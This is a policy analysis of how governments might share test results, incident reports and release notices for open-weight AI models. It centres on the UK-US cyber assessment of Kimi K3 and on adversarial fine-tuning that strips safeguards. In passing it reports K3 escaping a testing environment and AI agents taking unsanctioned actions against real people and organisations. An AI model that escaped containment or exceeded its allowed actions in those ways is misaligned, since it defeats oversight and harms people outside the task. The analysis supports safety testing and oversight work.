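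The successful texts mostly gave later drafters something definite to work with. The OECD had a definition that legislators could copy. The Seoul companies had promised a document, so people could check whether they had produced it. The Vienna Convention was looser, but it committed its parties to research and regular meetings, and they were already trying to negotiate limits. In the Chengdu paragraph, both sides can accept the phrase because it does not say what either must do. China gets an endorsement of open models, which its companies lead in publishing, and the United States gets a qualification that it can use against them, so neither has an obvious reason to want the phrase defined.

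For now, the sceptics have the stronger argument about this text, but the text may still help governments a little if they want to test open models before release. Before Chengdu, such a government risked looking hostile to openness itself. Its diplomats and ministers can now point out that 21 economies, including the two with the strongest developers, attached a security condition to their support. That point would be more persuasive if someone put in writing what the condition was.

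On 24 July, the day after the ministers met, APEC's High-Level Forum on AI issued a separate statement in the same city. It repeated the ministers' sentence about open-source models word for word and added nothing about what strong security assurance would involve. The obvious occasion to define the term is the next ministerial meeting, in Viet Nam in 2027. APEC's working group on the digital economy could start earlier, in the policy dialogues on AI that APEC has promised.

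## Sharing information before and after a release

Governments can share information about open models without first agreeing on what "strong security assurance" means. One government can warn another that a powerful model is about to become public, or pass on a test score, without either changing its law on releases. In July 2026, British and American testers published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 four days before anyone could download it. The testers had no authority to act on the result, and apparently nobody in China took part.

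### Five kinds of information

| Information | Who has it | Who needs it | When it is useful | What blocks exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned release | Developer, sometimes its government | Testers, cloud hosts, defenders of critical systems | Before the upload | Trade secrets, fear of political pressure |
| Test results | Developers, evaluation institutes | Officials, defenders, buyers | Mostly before the upload | Classified tests, trade secrets |
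| Test methods | Evaluation institutes, researchers | Other testers | At any time | Developers could train on the tests, attackers could copy them |
| Incidents | Victims, developers, hosts, police | Other likely victims, testers | Within hours or days | Liability, embarrassment, intelligence sources |
| Known harmful derivatives | Repositories, security firms, police | Hosts, other repositories, investigators | As long as copies circulate | A public list would lead attackers to the files |

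Notice of a release is often public already. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers in October 2026, it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which any official could have read, to release the full weights by 4 November. A formal notice would matter more for developers that upload weights without warning, or for facts that a company would rather leave out of a launch post. Moonshot was unusually open about such facts. Maier calls its account of the model's exploit-writing frank, though he adds that outsiders could not yet check its benchmark figures.

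Test results are harder to share, because they are only as convincing as the evidence behind them. A government that has tested a model with classified questions about nuclear weapons can tell an ally that the model did alarmingly well. But it can show the evidence only to people with the right clearances, and a rival would have little reason to believe it. Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights make cooperation easier, since researchers anywhere can inspect a published model without trusting another government. Before a model is published, though, outsiders can inspect it only if the developer gives them access.

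According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's AI safety institute wants evaluators to be as transparent as possible about their methods but to withhold sensitive test questions and details of successful jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Attackers could misuse this material, and developers could train on it, deliberately or not, which would leave their models' later scores with very little meaning.

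Instead of naming or linking to a harmful derivative, a government could share its hash, a short code computed from the file. A repository could then block exact copies without learning where else to find them. Internet companies already do this with known images of child abuse. But changing a single weight produces a new hash, so the method only catches unaltered copies. Governments would also disagree about which derivatives to list. A model without refusals is useful both to criminals and to the security staff who investigate them, as Hugging Face found when it analysed a break-in to its own systems.

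### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot launched K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

The testers used two main tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model tries to build an attack from a known vulnerability. It can earn credit for crashing the program, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and taking control of what the program does next. The top stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. The attack would take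 a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was therefore better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at it, but well behind the best closed models. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are unnamed, which makes the gap hard for anyone else to check.

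K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models had managed six and seven. But an attacker can try again, and if every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so at that price 22 attempts would cost about $1,000. This is only a rough guide, because one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and because failed attempts on a real network would set off alarms that the simulated network lacks.

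K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks. The testers had switched off the operators' filters on the American models to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so for a criminal without special access, K3 was probably closer to the American models than it appears in the table.

UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of unexplained "specifics" of K3's hosting, and K3's overall hacking score depends on ExploitBench alone. Part of the reason may have been secrecy, since running private tests on a developer's servers reveals the tasks to the developer, and British and American officials are unlikely to want to show theirs to a Chinese company. Testers can avoid this by running downloaded weights themselves, and AISI had said it would test K3 on the same basis as other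 open models once the weights were public. Waiting until then protects the tasks, but the results come too late to affect the release.

#### Did the tests underestimate K3?

Some people who use these models for security work suspected that the token limit had cut K3 off before it had done its best, because K3 tends to use many tokens and each attempt on the network ended after 100 million. AISI's other work gives this some support. UK AISI had conceded that its setup probably underestimated open models slightly, and it reports in a separate study that raising limits on computation changes how capable AI agents appear. The American models would presumably have gained from a higher limit too, so the criticism casts more doubt on K3's own score than on the gap between K3 and those models.

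Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain K3's poor hacking scores, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and so leave few examples to imitate. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, K3 was weak at hacking mainly because it had seen few examples, and anyone with the weights could train it on more.

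K3.1 Pro is an example of that worry. Moonshot made it by training K3 further, with much more reinforcement learning, and within about three months had a model that roughly matched a closed model from June in AISI's tests. Few other companies could afford that much training. Still, a test before release measures only what the model can do at the time of the test.

#### A fast test without a brake

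CAISI had taken longer to evaluate an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot published its weights on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation 36 days later, on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities in web applications, K2 Thinking scored 50.5%, DeepSeek V3.1 36.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 65.6%. CAISI also found that people downloaded K2 Thinking from Hugging Face only a tenth as often in its first month as they had downloaded DeepSeek R1 in its first month. The evaluation could help buyers and defenders, but it came too late to affect the release.

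The K3 test came earlier mainly because Moonshot sold access for eleven days before it published the weights. The institutes also had practice working together. According to UK AISI, they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, before the developers deployed them. Those tests relied on the developers' cooperation. In the K3 report, the institutes don't credit Moonshot with any help or mention any Chinese government body.

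They also do not mention any power to delay the release of the weights, and neither British nor American law gave them one. If they had found that K3 could reliably break into well-defended networks, they could have published a warning, written to Moonshot, or asked diplomats to contact Beijing, but the US-China incident channel did not exist until September.

### The network of evaluation institutes

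CAISI and AISI belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to UK AISI. They renamed it after meeting in San Diego in 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", and the members now focus on measuring AI systems well.

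China, home to most leading open-weight developers, is not a member, but it has possible counterparts. Loke and Casper mention a government-affiliated Chinese think tank that tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks.

Network members have tested models together. In July 2025, UK AISI described a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The members ran it to improve the methods for testing agents.

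The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, during a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance covers the matters at issue in the argument about K3's token limit: how independent evaluators can choose tests that suit the purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and record what happened.

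Three institutes also published essays on open questions, which UK AISI summarises. Singapore's essay considers how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. This is difficult for open-weight models, because thousands of users build their own systems around the same file. France's institute advises evaluators with limited time to start by identifying what decision a test will inform and who will make it. The K3 assessment fits this advice poorly, because no official had a decision to make about the release.

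The Network is better suited to sharing methods than warnings. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting includes nothing about advance notice of releases or a duty to pass on results. Pairs of allies share results more easily. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, and in May 2026 AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings. A state outside these partnerships has to wait for results to be published, even though criminals can download the same model and use it to attack that state's hospitals.

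### Reporting incidents

After a release, governments need to hear about harm. Laws in the EU and California require it to be reported, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel between their governments.

| | EU | California | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Frontier developer; members of the public may also report | Either government |
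| To whom | The Commission's AI Office | State Office of Emergency Services | The other government |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | No public threshold |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No public deadline |

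The EU defines reportable incidents more broadly than California does. A company that follows the EU's code of practice has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's law covers deaths or injuries that result when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or when a developer loses control of a model. It also covers catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring. The provision on stolen weights can hardly apply to an open-weight model, since anyone is allowed to download the weights.

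Much less is known about the US-China channel. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for incidents that could affect national security. By November he described a direct way for either government to alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who compares the channel to Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow and worries that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

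In principle, information could pass between the three arrangements. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, which could alert the Chinese government. A Chinese developer with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must report serious incidents to the EU. But the EU has no part in the US-China channel, and a report can take 15 days to reach California's office before anyone considers whether to forward it.

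Some useful warnings would probably meet none of the thresholds. In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security told Bloomberg that K3 had escaped from a testing environment made by AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The model did not try to break into other companies' websites, so it did not cause the kind of harm that the EU and California thresholds require. Yet others testing downloaded copies of K3 would have wanted to know at once, and they learned of the escape through the press.

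The duties also rely on the developer noticing an incident. Even with a hosted model, a third party may know first, as when AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own tests. With open weights, reporting depends almost entirely on victims, journalists or researchers telling the developer what happened.

#### An incident with no known developer

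Suppose criminals disable the computers of a hospital in Lyon using a model called Jackdaw, which an anonymous account uploaded to a repository months earlier. The EU's cybersecurity rules require the hospital to send a first warning about the attack within 24 hours, but they do not require anyone to identify the model used.

The AI Act requires the provider to report. Whoever made Jackdaw probably used far too little compute to count as a provider, and would not come forward anyway. If Jackdaw derives from a systemic-risk model, the original developer might have to report once it hears of the attack, but it could reasonably answer that someone else changed the model. California would be unlikely to receive a report unless many people were hurt. The US-China channel is for incidents involving each government's own models, and if a person in a third country made Jackdaw by altering Chinese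 weights, it is unclear whose model it is.

Investigators can sometimes trace which model Jackdaw was made from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so if police recover the file, they can compare it with published models and look for a close match. A match identifies the parent model but not the person who altered it. A model distilled from another may match nothing, and if the criminals ran Jackdaw on their own machines, the police may never see the file.

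The victim's government should therefore be able to file an incident report that leaves the attack's origin blank. The report could give the date, the method of attack, a hash of any recovered file and the suspected parent model, with a note on how sure the investigators are. Other governments could check it against their own cases, and the parent model's developer could help confirm the match. The report would need careful wording, because a message that "a Chinese model attacked a French hospital" could cause the confusion that LaRoche fears. Where the parent model was developed does not show who carried out the attack.

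### A minimum notification scheme

None of this gives other governments reliable notice before an upload. A scheme for that purpose could be quite small. It might apply to new open-weight models trained with more than 10^25 operations or with more than 2 trillion parameters, and oblige developers to tell their own government:

- when they plan to publish, and under what licence
- how many parameters the model has, and whether it is above the compute threshold
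- how well it can hack, before and after testers try to undo its safeguards through further training
- how testers in other countries can use it before the upload

Further training may also undo safeguards other than refusals. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but one that might not withstand fine-tuning. The last item could be an account on the developer's servers. After publication, testers would repeat a few tests on the downloaded model to check that it was the one they had examined.

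Each government would forward the notice to the other governments' evaluation institutes. Chinese developers already register exports with the Ministry of Commerce, and they may well prefer reporting to their own government over sending technical details directly to the US government. In the EU, the AI Office could collect the notices. The United States would need a new law or a voluntary agreement with its developers to collect them.

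A waiting period of 14 days would be close to what some companies already do. Moonshot released the weights of both K3 and K3.1 Pro eleven days after launch, and Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks. The joint assessment of K3 was finished within seven days of launch, although it was narrow and preliminary. After the 14 days, the developer could release the weights regardless of the test results, unless its own country's law prevented it.

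Governments would have to keep the notice confidential and use it only for testing and defence. They could publish a summary of the test results on the day of the upload. The scheme would need one exception to let governments warn hospitals, power companies and software makers earlier if the tests revealed a particular danger to them.

#### Would it leak secrets?

A release date is valuable to a developer's rivals, and it is more likely to leak if more governments receive the notice. The date is hardly a secret, though, when a company launches a hosted version first. Details of the training are more sensitive. According to The Decoder, Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that are under American export controls. A Chinese company that told foreign officials exactly how much compute it had used, and on what machines, might be giving them evidence for sanctions.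 This is a good reason for governments to ask only whether a model is above the threshold. The number of parameters will be public on the day of the upload anyway.

Governments that receive the notices also have their own hackers, who might use early access to prepare attacks. The risk is greater with unreleased models, because a hosted model already on sale gives them little they could not buy. Testers should share working exploits only with the maker of the vulnerable software, and share only scores with everyone else.

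#### Would it become a veto?

Developers have some reason to fear that a 14-day period would be extended to 28 days, and that officials would then ask for more time until they felt comfortable. A government could also use the time to press cloud hosts not to offer a rival country's model. A fixed end date that governments could not extend would address the first problem but not the second, because each government would still have power over companies on its territory.

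Advance notice can help even without a veto, although K3 seems to support the complaint that it achieves nothing. Two weeks is enough for a software maker to fix some of the flaws a model has found, and for cloud hosts to prepare filters. Officials can also try to persuade developers to limit a model, and Moonshot's decision to weaken K3.1 Pro suggests that developers sometimes do this without an order. But if a model could disable well-defended power grids, two weeks' warning would help little.

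The greater difficulty for China may be that the bargain is uneven. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so Beijing would send many notices and receive few. It could reasonably ask for something in return, perhaps notice of new American hosted models, which American companies would dislike giving. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but they would be sharing methods rather than notices of releases. China's public summary of the dialogue did not mention this exchange.

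Loke and Casper would start with a working group of technical experts from both countries, advised by the main developers. The group could later draft standards for high-risk open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, also thinks cooperation might start with sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The next large Chinese release would be a good trial. If its developer again sells access before publishing the weights, Chinese and American testers could run the same public benchmark on the hosted version and compare scores without having to reveal their private tests.

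## Accepting another country's tests or rules

A government that receives another country's test results can ignore them or repeat the tests. Under mutual recognition, it gives up some of that freedom by accepting the other country's tests in place of its own. Developers have good reason to want mutual recognition. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), they won't want to give each evaluation institute access in a different way or go through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence.

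### Data, certificates and rules

States can recognise three different things, and each requires more trust than the one above it in the table.

| What a state accepts | What it still decides | Working example |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Its own rules, and whether the product meets them | OECD system for chemical safety data |
| Certificates | Its own rules | EU agreements on conformity assessment |
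| Rules | Whether the other country's rules are still equivalent | EU decisions on data protection |

Suppose a laboratory in India tests how toxic a new pesticide is to fish. If the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, French officials must accept the study and cannot make the manufacturer repeat it in Europe. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* says governments must accept such tests "for assessment purposes", so France still decides whether its farmers may use the pesticide. The EU and the United States both take part in the system, but the EU has kept the weedkiller atrazine off its market for about twenty years while American farmers still use it.

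All 38 OECD members and seven other countries participate in the system, which saves the chemical industry about €309 million a year, according to OECD's *Testing of chemicals*. The OECD lists the seven as Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand, so China is outside the system. Governments built it in stages over 16 years. They agreed to accept each other's data in 1981, added a framework for recognising each other's checks on laboratories in 1989, and opened the system to non-members in 1997, according to OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

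Certificates come from conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the rules of the market where it will be sold. The European Commission lists agreements on this with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. Under the agreement with Japan, an approved Japanese body can certify that a radio meets European rules, and the radio then enters the EU without further tests. The EU has to trust that the Japanese body knows the European rules and can test for them competently, but it does not have to accept Japan's own standards for radio safety.

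Even this modest arrangement often fails. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) examines the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, which covered six kinds of product. Only two of its six parts worked, and they covered a fifth of the expected trade. The part on medicines came into use from 2017, after inspectors from both sides had spent several years studying each other's methods. Politics can also end a working arrangement. Switzerland had aligned its law on medical devices with the EU's, which makes recognition easier, according to the preamble of their agreement (European Union, 2017). In 2021 the EU declined to update the part of the agreement on medical devices because wider negotiations had broken down, and Swiss manufacturers lost its benefits although nothing was wrong with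 their tests.

Accepting another country's rules is the most ambitious kind of recognition. EU law restricts sending personal data abroad, but if the European Commission decides that a country's protection is adequate, companies can send data there without special safeguards. The EU's Court of Justice interprets "adequate" as "essentially equivalent". In 2015 and 2020 it struck down decisions in favour of the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. Adequacy decisions are usually one-sided, though the EU and Japan recognised each other's rules in 2019. For goods, Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two cases of mutual recognition of rules, one inside the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. Both depend on unusually close economic integration.

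For open models, accepting China's rules would mean that the European Commission decides any release lawful in China also satisfies the AI Act. The Commission could hardly decide that, because the Chinese law and the AI Act have such different purposes.

### What regulators learned from the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification used to be one of the best examples of regulators trusting each other. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017, and foreign regulators accepted its approval with limited checks of their own. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

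Investigators found that the FAA had not properly understood this software. The agency had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about how the software worked. For this software, European regulators were relying on Boeing, although they thought they were relying on the FAA.

Other regulators then quickly lost trust in the FAA. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the FAA a day after that. The FAA cleared the redesigned plane in November 2020, but the EU completed its own review before clearing it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

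A government that recognises another country's assessment therefore needs to know who did the work, which in AI is usually the developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on checking AI, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party (some allow both). The independent checks tend to come at certification rather than during development.

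### What AI law already allows

Under the AI Act, an assessor outside the EU can do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the assessor meets the Act's requirements or equivalent ones. The Act's preamble encourages the Commission to seek such agreements. But these assessors deal only with high-risk AI systems, a category based on use that includes some medical devices and some systems that identify people by their faces. European assessors cannot certify general-purpose models, so assessors in London or Beijing could not certify Heron either. Its developer would answer directly to the Commission.

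*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) proposes agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met a shared baseline for safety and ethics. That could work for a diagnostic system sold to hospitals, but an open-weight model has no certificate, and people can run it in any region anyway.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows more use of foreign testing. Developers who sign it must normally have independent outside evaluators test a systemic-risk model, and these can be British or American organisations. The Commission can then consider the results without an agreement with the evaluators' government, but still makes its own judgment. Under the code, safety measures should also withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how the developer plans to release the model. This makes the code more useful for open models than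 a certificate designed for finished products would be.

California's SB 53 contains a true but narrow recognition clause. The state's emergency office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its requirements for reporting critical incidents are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard meets the state's reporting duty by following it, and breaks California law if it doesn't. The clause doesn't cover safety tests, and the office cannot designate a foreign law. Legislators who wanted to recognise foreign incident reports could still copy most of the clause.

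#### Technical standards

Standards would make recognition easier, because two governments that use the same one need not argue about whether their tests are equivalent. The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023 and covers how an organisation manages AI. Anthropic has a certificate under it, and China has adopted it as a national standard. Other countries already accept such certificates without a treaty, because the bodies that accredit certifiers in different countries recognise each other. But the auditor checks that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, and a company that passes could still publish a dangerous model.

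European standards bodies have been working since 2023 on standards for the AI Act, mostly for high-risk systems. The work has run late, which is one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. Providers of general-purpose models still rely mainly on the code of practice.

No standard yet specifies how to test an open model for dangerous abilities. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), evaluation methods differ as a result, which makes it hard for others to verify or reproduce the evidence that a model is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the evaluation institutes and their governments could create a standard if the institutes agreed on the steps for testing one kind of danger and the governments wrote those steps into national rules.

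### The case for recognising an assessment

Suppose the British government has assessed Heron and found it safe enough to publish. Should France accept that finding? The argument that it should has four premises:

1. Britain and France would be assessing the same object.
2. The British tests are comparable to those France would run.
3. France has good reason to trust the British assessors.
4. If the approval turns out to be mistaken, someone can correct it.

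#### The same object

Open weights make this premise easier to satisfy in one respect. Two governments can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file, whereas the operator of a hosted model can change it at any time. But people will also use Heron's derivatives, which users can make by fine-tuning the model, merging it with another, compressing it or connecting it to tools. Nobody has to assess these derivatives before people use them. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that an evaluation of the original model does not transfer to its derivatives.

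In a pilot test by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, open models deliberately modified to remove their refusals had almost no safeguards left. Such versions are common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) refers to thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Modification after approval is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for cars, whose approvals countries recognise even though owners can modify them. An owner who tampers with the brakes endangers the people near one car, but someone who removes a model's refusals can upload the result for everyone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that ordinary users therefore don't need the skill to alter a model themselves, because a professional team can do it once and republish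 the model.

The premise can still hold if Britain and France assess both Heron and whatever a capable team could make from it on a stated budget.

#### Comparable tests

Testers can currently reach very different conclusions about the same kind of safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that designers of defences against harmful fine-tuning often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best ones withstand only several hundred training steps. A French official who read only the designers' results would trust the model far too much.

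More work on testing methods could fix this, at least for one danger at a time. Governments could even keep different thresholds, as long as they measured the same thing.

#### Trustworthy assessors

France has reason to trust Britain's AISI, which has published many evaluations and works closely with other institutes. But a partner has to trust an institute's political superiors as well as its engineers. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, and that the results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

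This trust hardly exists between the United States and China, and neither government would accept the other's assurance that a model is harmless. They could perhaps begin by watching each other work, as the medicines inspectors did.

#### A mistake that someone can correct

The other three premises are weak in places, but governments could strengthen them, whereas this one is false for published weights. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within three days of the second crash. A government can ban a pesticide, and a court can stop further transfers of data. These measures prevent further harm, though they don't undo the harm already done. Once Heron's weights are public, no government can withdraw them from everyone who has a copy.

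When France accepts the British finding, it gives up a second assessment. Rejecting the finding would not keep the file out of France, but a second assessment might have found the danger while the developer could still keep the weights private.

Recognition can greatly reduce safety if it lets a developer choose its assessor. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one country's assessment, and five countries accept each other's approvals. If their errors are independent and the developer can try all five, the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If all five had to approve it, the chance would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Real assessors use similar tests and miss similar things, so both figures would be closer to 10%. Requiring several approvals is still much safer than accepting any one of them.

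Some decisions about open models are easier to reverse. France could accept the British finding when deciding whether its hospitals may buy services built on Heron, and cancel the contracts if the finding proved wrong. States could also recognise each other's warnings more readily than their approvals. A mistaken warning costs the developer time and money, but it can publish later. (A government might be tempted to issue warnings about its rivals' models, so partners would need to see the evidence.)

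### Accepting the data and keeping the verdict

The chemical system offers a way around much of this. France could accept British test data on Heron without accepting the British conclusion. Suppose testers removed Heron's refusals and it then took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. British officials might consider that tolerable because better models were already public, while French officials might not. Each government could decide under its own law, and neither would need to pay to repeat the tests.

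To be usable abroad, the data would have to include:

- the hash of the file that the testers started from
- the tasks, or a careful description of them if they are secret
- the number of attempts, the tools and the limit on computation
- what the testers did to remove safeguards or add skills, and what it cost
- the result of every attempt, including the failures
- who ran the test and who paid for it

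AI has no equivalent yet of the inspections behind the chemical system. Those inspections check compliance with rules on good laboratory practice, which were first introduced after American officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test, a large testing company, had falsified safety studies. According to the OECD, a country's obligation to accept data covers only products within the scope of the national programme that monitors compliance. An agreement on AI test data would probably need inspectors who could visit an institute or company, read its logs and rerun a sample of its tests.

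Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can check a tester's work by repeating the published tests on the same file. These checks would reveal careless or dishonest work too late to affect that release, but other governments would know how far to trust the tester next time.

Repeating tests is also more likely to be useful for AI models than for chemicals. Repeating a pesticide study on the same species of fish adds little information and kills more fish, but a second team testing an AI model may find an ability that the first one missed. Governments should therefore accept each other's data but keep the right to add their own tests, especially when the first team found nothing worrying.

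### Testing what a model could become

Ordinary safety tests examine a model as its developer releases it. A credible test of an open model must also examine what the model can do after someone has trained its safeguards away, and preferably after they have trained it to be better at the dangerous task. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its open-weight model, this way in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe playing a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing. They assumed the attacker could do a lot of extra training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

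The researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, after which it complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared those versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" danger level in both fields.

The extra training raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing to answer. It still did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and it could not match human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, an outside organisation, ran further tests and found it about level with o3. The training made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The original model had not refused the hacking tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons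 such as managing its time badly or stopping too soon. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available from open models, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. They acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case because their training data were limited and their tools simple. They gave the extra training only to gpt-oss, not to the open models they compared it with. The same training would probably have improved those models too, which makes the conclusion about added risk more convincing. But this doesn't help establish the absolute level of danger, which the researchers say developers should also consider.

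Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI made the decision under its own framework and without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without publishing comparable tests. The objection is fair, though SecureBio's part in the work slightly weakens it. A foreign government could use OpenAI's data, but it would have no independent reason to accept OpenAI's conclusion.

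#### Work since then

The practice has spread slowly. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

But researchers have begun to make the tests comparable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and method. It scored the altered models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they helped with harmful requests. It counted only versions that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge poses little threat. In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74, including five with special defences. This shows that a government should give very little credit for refusals when it assesses an open model.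 It does not show that all 21 models are dangerous, because most were small and the test measured willingness to help more than dangerous skill.

A safeguard may deserve more credit if it works by keeping the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. Tse and colleagues consider filtering such material out of the training data one of the most durable defences available, but it doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on its abilities, and a model can also look up what it doesn't know. Casper and colleagues point out that even a defence that survives thousands of training steps may delay an attacker by only a few minutes, at a cost of tens of dollars. Testers should therefore report how much time and money it takes to restore an ability, not just whether they managed it.

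The framework by Tse and colleagues comes from Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. It calls worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open release, and would allow full release only if the risk from maliciously altered versions is also acceptable. The framework is voluntary and leaves the decision with the developer. But Z.ai now recommends much the same kind of test that OpenAI used, which gives the US and Chinese institutes something specific to standardise if they want to recognise each other's tests.

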